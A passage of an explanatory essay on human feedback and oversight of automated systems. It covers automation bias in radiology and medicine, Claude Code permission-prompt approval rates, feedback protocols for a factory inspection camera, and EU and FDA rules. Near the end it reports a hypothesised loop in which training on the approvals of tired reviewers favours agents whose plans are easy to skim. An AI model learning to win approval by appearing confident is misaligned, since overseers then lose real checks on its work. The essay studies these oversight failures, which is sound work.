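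Alert studies rarely report the numbers needed to separate sensitivity from the criterion, but we can calculate how habitual approval should affect both. Suppose the neutral judge from the first table reads half of the prompts and clicks "approve" on the rest without looking. The judge then catches 42% of the errors and raises false alarms on 8% of harmless items. The formulas give a sensitivity of 1.2 and a criterion of 0.8, so the judge appears both less able to detect errors and more reluctant to flag them, although neither has changed on the prompts the judge reads.

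### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running many of these commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

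Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, for the same reason as the override rates in hospitals. If only three commands in 100 deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%, and Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users read and object in some situations, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

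Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

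With so many testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the low overall figure. The setting might explain it. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than a programmer at work. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder.

The decline from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but it also fits tiredness, since testers who had seen 50 prompts had usually worked longer. The prompts before the dangerous one were presumably harmless, so testers may also have come to expect only harmless prompts, as in the prevalence effect. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the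 position of the dangerous command at random.

It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is needed to calculate their sensitivity. Real users reject 3% of prompts, and that figure can serve as a rough substitute. It gives the testers a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 1.5, so they were much worse at spotting dangerous commands than the judges in the first table, and also more reluctant to refuse. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout a session, their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If that rate dropped to 0.5% during the session, their sensitivity hardly changed and they only became more reluctant to refuse.

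Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some time used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. No prompts appear in those sessions, so users make no judgements that could be used to correct the assistant.

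### Going along with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, and a supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

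| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions clearly influenced even the very experienced radiologists. But the table doesn't show how many mammograms they would have rated correctly without suggestions, so part of the difference could come from good advice helping them rather than bad advice misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and its error rate of 12 in 40 was high, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

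*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include readings without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked.

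Readers caught a median of 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed when they read alone, and 39% when they read with the AI. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second with the AI (0.44 instead of 0.47). Taib and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced search effort, though a change of 6% seems small next to the drop in detection.

On the healthy cases, by contrast, the readers did better with the AI. They correctly dismissed 39% of the cases it had falsely marked, compared with 21% without it, although automation bias should have led them to accept the marks. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers may dismiss false marks. Another possible explanation is that the readers trusted the AI in both kinds of case, and that low scores may have reassured them on the healthy ones. The system showed a score from 0 to 100 next to each mark and marked any area that scored at least 10.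 AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with marks of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it when they read alone, and only two did when they saw those scores.

The readers called fewer cases suspicious in both groups, which looks like a stricter criterion in signal detection terms. The order of the readings could have contributed, because everyone read without AI first. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers also had little experience with AI support. People who have learned a system's weak points may respond differently.

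Warning people about AI errors beforehand does not seem to be enough to stop the errors from affecting their judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. They had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

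The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of their cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest. The trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced the effect.

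AI support can still make people more accurate overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were better at telling which women had cancer with AI than without it. If an AI system misses a tenth of all cancers and readers' accuracy on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, a gain of 3.6 points on the other cancers would make up for the loss.

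That average is the wrong measure of how well feedback corrects the system. The system can learn only from cases where a person rightly disagrees with it, and those are the cases that automation bias reduces. An inspector who always agreed with the camera would be as accurate as the camera, but their feedback would never improve it.

### From wrong verdicts to wrong corrections

Suppose a camera flags 1,000 parts, of which 50 are truly defective, and the software treats every part marked "fine" as an example of normal. An inspector who misses 30% of the defects teaches the system that 15 defective parts are normal. With the judges from the first table, the 1,000 parts would turn out like this:

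| Judge | Defects marked "fine" | Sound parts marked "defect" | All "defect" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 | 151 | 193 |
| Stricter | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Less sensitive | 15 | 293 | 328 |

The inspector who is stricter about calling parts defective makes the fewest mistakes in total but does the most damage to a memory bank, because only parts marked "fine" enter it, and one wrong entry can hide later defects of the same kind. The less sensitive inspector passes fewer defects but leaves many false alarms uncorrected. If "defect" verdicts become rarer during a shift, the inspector may be getting stricter, and if they become more common, sensitivity may be falling. A change in the parts could also make these verdicts rarer or more common, so the log alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

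Wrong verdicts are also hard to find afterwards because they are rare. Only about 2% of the parts that the less sensitive inspector marks "fine" are defective.

Adjusting the threshold instead of the memory bank doesn't avoid the problem. That method estimates the camera's miss rate from the defects that people find among flagged and passed parts. Suppose there are 100 defects, of which the camera flags 90 and passes 10, so it misses 10%. If inspectors recognise 70% of the defects in both groups, they find 63 and 7, and the estimate is still 10%. But they may recognise fewer among the passed parts, because defects are rarer there and the inspectors may know that the camera passed them. If they recognise only 40% of those defects, they find 4 instead of 7, and the estimate drops to 6%. A factory with a limit of 7% would then accept the camera.

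A second inspector who also missed 30% of the defects, but independently of the first, would reduce the 15 wrongly passed parts to four or five. If both inspectors missed the same defects because the camera gave those defects low scores, the second would catch none of the 15.

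## How should feedback be asked for?

A factory decides which brackets its inspectors see, what question they answer, how many people judge each bracket, and what happens to the answer, though it has little control over how tired or trusting the inspectors are. These decisions make up a feedback protocol. Most of them trade information against effort, and some change the verdicts.

### The form of the question

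A yes-or-no question is quick to answer and suits brackets, because each one either ships or doesn't. But the answer doesn't record how sure the inspector is. An inspector who thinks a bracket is 45% likely to be cracked and one who is certain it is sound both press "fine", and the memory bank treats the two verdicts the same.

A rating scale records more information, but people use scales differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated movements. Some used only four levels and others used as many as 12, so the same rating could mean different things depending on who gave it.

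Comparisons avoid this problem. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in two ways, by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better of two, with ties allowed. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings (0.795) than when they scored them (0.697), on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. They made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons were also faster than ratings when people judged picture captions.

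People can compare more than two items at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing pairs of behaviours and one for comparing groups of them. Group comparisons produced the better-trained system in seven of ten sessions. This result is encouraging but could easily be due to luck.

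A comparison ranks items without showing whether any of them is good enough. An inspector can say which of two brackets has the deeper crack even when neither should ship. Zhao and colleagues therefore used scores that the experts agreed on to establish how good the items were, and comparisons to rank them. Comparisons are more useful for chatbot answers, which often have no clear pass mark.

Written corrections carry the most information and usually take the most work. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people watched videos of an assistive robot and described what it should do differently, in 4 to 226 words. They reported less effort and frustration than with a questionnaire, but only when the researchers excluded one participant from the analysis. Buttons for common corrections might save typing. In *RecalibrateGPT*, Wani (2026) had 12 people compare an ordinary chat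 with one that had such buttons, for example to steer an answer back to the original goal. They rated the workload at 2.7 out of 7 with the buttons and 5.4 without, but they were judging prepared screens that Wani had designed.

A "not sure" button lets inspectors keep doubtful parts out of the memory bank. The factory should send those parts to a second inspector, because discarding them would leave the hardest cases out of the feedback.

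### Should the inspector see the camera's answer?

British mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues caught far fewer of the AI's missed cancers when they could see its marks. Those cases matter most for correcting the AI, so readers should judge first without seeing its answer. People should also judge without seeing the software's answer when the aim is to measure how often the two agree. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), three native speakers compared chatbot answers without seeing an automated judge's choices. When neither side called a tie, they chose the same answer as the judge 88% to 93% of the time. If they had seen its choices, some of that agreement could have been deference.

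Hiding the answer also has a drawback, since the same mammogram readers dismissed more false marks when they had the AI's scores. A factory can get both benefits by recording two verdicts. The inspector gives a first verdict, which the software locks before showing the camera's score. The inspector can then give a different final verdict. The locked verdict goes into the correction channel, and the final one decides what happens to the bracket. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) describes a similar lock for people comparing synthetic voices, who had to submit an overall preference before they saw detailed questions, so that the questions couldn't influence it.

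On the bracket line, the factory would have to hide the score and also mix in brackets that the camera passed. Otherwise, the inspector would know that everything in the tray had triggered an alarm.

### Seeded cases and the feedback people get

The factory mixes seeded cases, which have known answers, into the inspector's work to measure how well the inspector judges. If the inspector then learns the right answer, the case also serves as training. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment from March 2026 that tested whether the proportion of positive cases in this training changes people's verdicts on other cases.

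The 290 participants used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They looked for cancerous cells, called blasts, among pictures of white blood cells. Two thirds of the pictures came without feedback, and in every group 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were seeded cases. The app revealed the right answer after each seeded case and ranked participants by their results on these cases. Blasts made up 20% of the seeded cases for some groups and 50% for others. Some groups answered yes or no, while others moved a slider to show how likely a blast was.

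When 20% of the seeded pictures showed blasts, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other pictures. Pooling nine yes-or-no answers per picture still left 28% missed. When 50% of the seeded pictures showed blasts, both individual and pooled answers had fewer misses but more false alarms. This looks more like a greater willingness to answer "blast" than a better ability to recognize one, so balanced feedback, with blasts in half the seeded pictures, is worthwhile mainly when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

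The effect carried over to image classifiers trained on the pooled labels. Classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels with a 28% miss rate missed 24% of the blasts in new pictures. Classifiers trained on labels from the balanced groups missed fewer and raised slightly more false alarms.

The slider helped as well. With 20% blasts in the seeded set, individuals missed about as many blasts with the slider as with yes or no, but pooled slider answers missed far fewer than pooled yes-or-no answers. Suppose three people put the chance of a blast at 40%, 45% and 90%. As yes-or-no answers, two of the three would be votes for "no blast", but the average of the three estimates is 58%, which points to a blast.

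Slider answers also allow a correction called recalibration:

log-odds of the corrected answer = α × log-odds of the original answer + β

The log-odds of a probability p is ln[p/(1 − p)], and the software fits α and β to the seeded cases, whose correct answers are known. Recalibrating each person's answers separately made them worse, raising individuals' misses to about 58%. The pooled answers were then consistently too low. Of the pictures with a pooled answer between 29% and 43%, about three quarters showed blasts. Recalibrating the pooled answers as well cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Among the groups with 20% feedback, classifiers trained on these labels missed the fewest blasts.

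The experiment covered one task, and one in five of its pictures showed a blast, a far higher rate than one defective bracket in 100. The prevalence effect would probably be stronger on the bracket line, and the factory would have fewer real defects to use as seeded cases.

### Why more judges may not help

Three judges who are each right with probability p, and who make their mistakes independently, reach a correct majority with probability

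p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time (0.729 + 0.243). If all three make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all miss the same faint cracks, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single judge. Most groups probably fall in between. If half of each judge's mistakes are on cases that everyone gets wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

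When individual judges are usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often. Three independent judges who each catch 40% of defects catch only 35% by majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reanalyses an earlier laboratory experiment that had a similar result. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

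The voting rule also matters. The table assumes independent judges who each miss 30% of defects and wrongly flag 10% of sound parts.

| Rule for calling a part defective | Defects missed | Sound parts called defective |
|---|---|---|
| One judge says so | 30% | 10% |
| At least two of three say so | 22% | 3% |
| At least one of three says so | 3% | 27% |

The last rule suits a memory bank because it lets in the fewest defects. But at three judgements per part, 300 judgements cover only 100 parts. It takes less work to ask for extra judgements only where a mistake would do lasting harm, such as before adding a part to the bank.

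### Pace and breaks

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, April 2026) proposes giving people fewer cases as they tire. Its method, FALCON, assigns each case to the AI or a person based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already judged.

The method assumes that people first warm up and then decline. If n is the number of cases judged so far, the person's accuracy is

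- during warm-up: start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²
- afterwards: floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Accuracy peaks after n_peak cases and has fallen halfway to its floor after n_mid, and k sets how steeply it falls. In one of the researchers' example settings, with a session of 200 cases, a person starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after ten cases. Accuracy is 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. n counts only the cases that the person judges.

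FALCON learns by trial and error in a simulation, with a reward for each correct answer. It also has to keep the person's share of the cases between a lower and an upper limit, for example 55% and 65%. A penalty grows for as long as the share is outside these limits. The lower limit prevents FALCON from leaving every case to the AI.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume people never tire. The table shows accuracy averaged over all ways of dividing the work, from the person judging everything to the AI judging everything.

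| Images | Best of the other methods | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Photographs that express emotions | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Mouse bone | 84.6 | 86.1 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when people tired quickly. When the researchers trained every method on the pattern of fatigue it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points with a person who hardly tired and by 5.0 points with one who tired rapidly.

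A program supplied all the human answers in these tests and made errors at the rate set by an assumed fatigue curve, so the results mainly show that allowing for fatigue helps when fatigue follows such a curve. FALCON also did best in a test that used a published curve from real mammogram readers, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but the answers were still simulated. The simulated people also made random errors when tired, whereas real inspectors may drift towards answering "fine".

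The model doesn't include recovery within a session, so it can't show when an inspector should take a break or for how long. A telephone call restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, which suggests that interruptions help. A factory can spread seeded cases evenly over the shift to see whether its own inspectors get worse as the shift goes on.

The timing of a question also affects the answer. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in a virtual-reality factory and rate, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether a robot kept enough distance. One group could open the rating window at any time. The other group saw it after every third crate the robot delivered.

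The prompts produced more ratings, 9.2 per person instead of 5.2, with no measurable increase in workload. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and they matched less closely how safe people said they had felt in a questionnaire afterwards. The prompts came just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs-up. Prompts at random moments might have worked better. The researchers also excluded four people who never gave a rating, and in normal use nobody would know what such people thought.

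### What giving feedback does to trust

Asking for more detailed corrections can also change how people see the system. In the face-detector experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, some of the 107 participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The detector never changed, but people who corrected the boxes thought it had deteriorated more than those who only marked results did. The researchers suggest that fixing errors by hand makes them easier to remember.

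The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That claim rests on the researchers' 2020 study, which supplied some of the data for the new analysis. In the new analysis, neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of feedback.

Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some also changed the list of five words that best explained it. The amount of feedback made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy, and all groups thought the software was improving even though it wasn't.

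Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, so drawing a new box repairs an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the software to think as they do. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, only the text software showed reasons for its answers.

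Looking for cracks in a bracket is more like finding a face in a photo than judging a list of words. If a factory asks inspectors to outline every crack, it will learn where the cracks are, but the inspectors may come to think that the camera is getting worse. Some distrust could help against automation bias. Whether or not it does, the factory should show inspectors the camera's results on its held-out set, because the study participants' impressions were wrong in both directions.

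### When should a correction take effect?

If a correction takes effect immediately, the next bracket with the same harmless sheen can pass without an alarm, but a mistaken verdict of "fine" also starts hiding defects right away. Checking corrections first prevents some of this damage but delays useful corrections too. The novelty gate doesn't catch wrong verdicts, so the factory needs a second person's verdict and a test on held-out images.

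People who give feedback may not mind a delay before the system changes. In the face-detector experiment, participants who believed the detector updated itself between rounds trusted it no more than those who knew their answers went to researchers. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and an inspector who dismisses the same false alarm for weeks may well lose patience.

A reasonable compromise is to move the bracket along immediately and update the memory bank once per shift, after the checks. The software should also store which verdict added each patch. If a verdict later turns out to be wrong, the factory can remove the patches it added without losing the other corrections.

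### A plan for 300 judgements a shift

Suppose an inspector on the bracket line can make 300 careful judgements per shift for the correction channel. As before, the camera flags 250 brackets (80 defective) and passes 9,750 (20 defective). The factory divides the judgements as follows:

- 200 flagged brackets, picked at random from the 250, while a colleague sorts the rest
- 60 brackets drawn at random from those the camera passed
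- 40 seeded brackets, half of them defective, with the right answer shown after the locked verdict

The software shuffles all 300 brackets and hides the camera's scores. This protects the inspector from automation bias and weakens the prevalence effect. About 28% of the brackets are defective. By the signal detection formula, an inspector with a sensitivity of 2 who adapts to that share would catch about 70% of defects. An inspector who looked only at passed brackets and adapted to their tiny share of defects would catch 2%.

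| Part | After one shift | After 20 shifts | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged | About 136 false alarms to correct, and precision to within 6.5 points | Precision to within 1.5 points | Defects that the camera passed |
| 60 unflagged | Probably no defects (88% chance) | Two or three defects on average, and a rough estimate of recall | Defects that the inspector can't see |
| 40 seeded | The inspector's catch rate, to within about 20 points | The catch rate to within 4.5 points | How many defects the camera misses |

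The flagged brackets are useful from the first day, since a few confirmed false alarms were enough to improve the toothbrush detector. The figures for 20 shifts assume that the camera stays the same. If the factory corrects the camera after every shift, the combined result averages 20 versions of it, and only the held-out set measures how the latest version performs.

The 60 unflagged brackets from one shift provide very little information. If no defects are found among them, the rule of three implies only that fewer than about 5% of passed brackets are defective, which could still be nearly 500 defective brackets a day. Even if the camera missed all 100 defects, the sample would have only a 45% chance of containing one.

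After 20 shifts, the inspector has judged 1,200 unflagged brackets. If two of them were defective, the camera probably misses between 2 and 59 defects a day, and its recall is between 58% and 98%. If none were defective, its recall is probably at least 77%. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every defect, so the factory has to adjust them using the inspector's catch rate on the seeded brackets.

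With a sensitivity of 2 and the mixed tray, the inspector will also judge about 7% of sound brackets defective. That is about four of the 60 unflagged brackets per shift, far more than the real defects among them. A second inspector therefore has to check every "defect" verdict on an unflagged bracket before anyone counts it as a miss.

The seeded brackets show whether the inspector is missing defects and, over many shifts, whether this gets worse as the day goes on. After 20 shifts, the factory could detect a drop of about nine points between the first and second halves of the shift. It needs a steady supply of new seeded brackets because inspectors will remember ones they have seen. Some should have defects that the camera missed, or the results will cover only the kinds of defect the camera already catches.

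A seeded set with a realistic share of defects, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* recommends for monitoring, would be of little use here. With one defective bracket in 100, a set of 40 would contain a defect only every two or three shifts. In this plan, the random sample is used to measure how common missed defects are, so the seeded set can stay half defective and half sound.

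Dropping the 60 unflagged brackets would save about ten minutes per shift if inspectors worked as fast as the expert who compared wildlife photographs. But the factory then could not estimate recall on its current production, and it would never find a kind of defect that the camera always misses. Inspectors would also know that every bracket in the tray was either flagged or a test.

Without the sample, a harmful correction could look like a success. Suppose mistaken "fine" verdicts cause the camera to pass 20 of the 80 defects it used to catch, while good corrections halve the 170 false alarms. Precision rises from 32% to 41%, but recall drops from 80% to 60%. Someone checking only the flagged brackets would see only the improvement in precision.

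The random sample would not reliably catch this either. Over 20 shifts, it would contain about five missed defects on average instead of 2.5, but even if the camera had not changed, it would contain five or more about 10% of the time. The factory could find more missed defects with the same effort by drawing 30 of the 60 brackets from the highest-scoring tenth of passed brackets and the other 30 from the rest. If 15 of the 20 missed defects are in the top tenth, as in the earlier example, the sample would contain nine or ten missed defects in 20 shifts instead of two or three.

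## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

Laws and company policies often call for a "human in the loop", a person who can check an AI system's decisions and overrule them. This power can correct the system only if the person sees the error, has time to consider it and knows enough to recognise it, and if the system changes in response to their objection.

Someone can have full authority and still be unable to correct anything. Even if the bracket inspector could stop the whole line, the defects the camera misses would still reach customers. In other jobs, the overseer sees the error but the system never changes. Suppose a credit-scoring program keeps marking down people who have recently moved house, and a loan officer, who can overturn any of its recommendations, overturns 40 of these in a month. If nobody reports those cases to the developers, the program will mark down the next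 such applicant too, and an officer at another branch may not notice.

If one condition is not fully met, meeting the others helps less. Suppose overseers see half of a system's errors, recognise 60% of those and object to every error they recognise. If half of their objections lead to a change, only 15% of the errors lead to a correction (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). Giving these overseers more authority to object would not raise that figure, because they already object whenever they recognise an error.

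### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose the overseers and monitor how the systems work. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing performance data after the sale.

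| What an overseer needs | Duty in the AI Act | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the error | Providers must enable overseers to monitor the system and detect anomalies | Whether anyone checks the cases that the system passed |
| Time | Deployers must give overseers "the necessary support" | How many cases one person may have to handle |
| Competence | Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence and training | What share of errors those people should catch |
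| Authority | Overseers must be able to override the output and stop the system | Whether objecting costs them anything at work |
| A system that changes | Providers must analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Whether a particular objection leads to a change |

Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since even physicians with AI training did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has the awareness duty, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer gets and how long each one may take.

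For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. This protects against one person's mistake, but the same automation bias could affect both people if they start from the match the software proposed.

Authorities will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments. Authorities can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but to find out whether the overseer catches errors, they need to plant errors in some of the cases the overseer reviews.

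Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. An example wrongly labeled "fine" can start such a loop if it enters the bracket camera's memory bank. The article doesn't distinguish between changing a model's weights and adding to a store of examples, so it could plausibly cover both.

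### When the EU rules apply

None of the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In the text of the amendment, the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

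The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 72, so it is unclear how much Article 72 can require until those rules apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

The Act covers most systems in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider may therefore stay outside the rules for longer by leaving an old system as it is than by redesigning it in response to feedback. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

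The bracket camera would probably never come under these duties, because under the amended Act, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. The duties might apply if the brackets hold up something heavy.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers to get a new authorisation for any change to an approved medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers can avoid this for planned changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

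The first part of the plan describes the intended modifications, the second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

For example, a plan for mammography software might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It would specify where the images come from, which held-out set tests the new version and what accuracy that version must reach. Some of the training images could come from cases that radiologists corrected, but their corrections could not change the software immediately unless the plan allowed for that.

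This lets the manufacturer legally update the product in response to feedback, with a test to catch bad corrections. It covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If radiologists discover an unexpected kind of error, fixing it may require a new submission, and the plan doesn't help anyone discover the error. The AI Act similarly allows systems that keep learning to change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first one.

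### Oversight as false comfort

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he writes that such policies take for granted that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the promise of a human check helps an agency justify an algorithm it should not have adopted. It also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when the algorithm does harm, because a person supposedly had the final say.

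The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which Green extends this warning to "meaningful" human involvement, a phrase policymakers often use to rule out rubber-stamping. He would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case before it could go ahead.

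Green's position rests on studies of how people use algorithmic advice, and later results support it. When they could see the AI's marks, for example, the British mammogram readers caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed. Green also told the Financial Times that people overseeing automated decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases to review and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

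The mammogram study can also support the opposite conclusion. The readers found most of those cancers when they read alone, so a better procedure might have kept more of that ability. Green's alternative also leaves a gap, because a public review before adoption can't reveal errors that begin later, when a supplier changes or a tool wears down, and someone still has to notice those during use.

### Designing the job for the overseer

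Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with much of Green's diagnosis but think that developers and employers could make oversight work. Users of AI agents have to approve the agent's steps while trying to do their own work. They may have to follow the agent's plan, tool choices and results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them.

Some researchers argue that supervising AI systems erodes the skills that supervision requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare situations that demand the most skill. Programmers who supervise coding agents, for instance, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

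Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could corrupt later training, even if no developer intends it. A tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly. The developer counts the approval as a success, so further training favours confident plans that are easy to skim, which are also easier to approve without checking. There is some evidence for separate parts of this loop, such as research on flattering chatbots, but they present the whole loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

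The proposed remedies start with having the agent ask for approval less often. A developer can define what the agent may do without permission and let software check anything that needs no human judgement. The agent can also finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the user can see how they relate. It would have to stop for explicit verification before a consequential step, and it might offer several options instead of the single one that users now accept or reject.

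Employers would have to change the job as well. They could move people between tasks, have experts regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding volume. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. Employers could also monitor the quality of oversight by planting test cases and checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be becoming less attentive.

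Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour just to score well on the measure. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait a few seconds before clicking. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine user judges a finished document, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while the plan is still unfolding.

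The paper has no experiment of its own and draws on research into older forms of automation, studies of overreliance and programmers' accounts of their work. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising an agent. It is therefore unclear whether these measures, alone or together, would help people catch more of an agent's errors, and at what cost. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, according to a McKinsey finding cited in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB.

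### Handing routine checks to software

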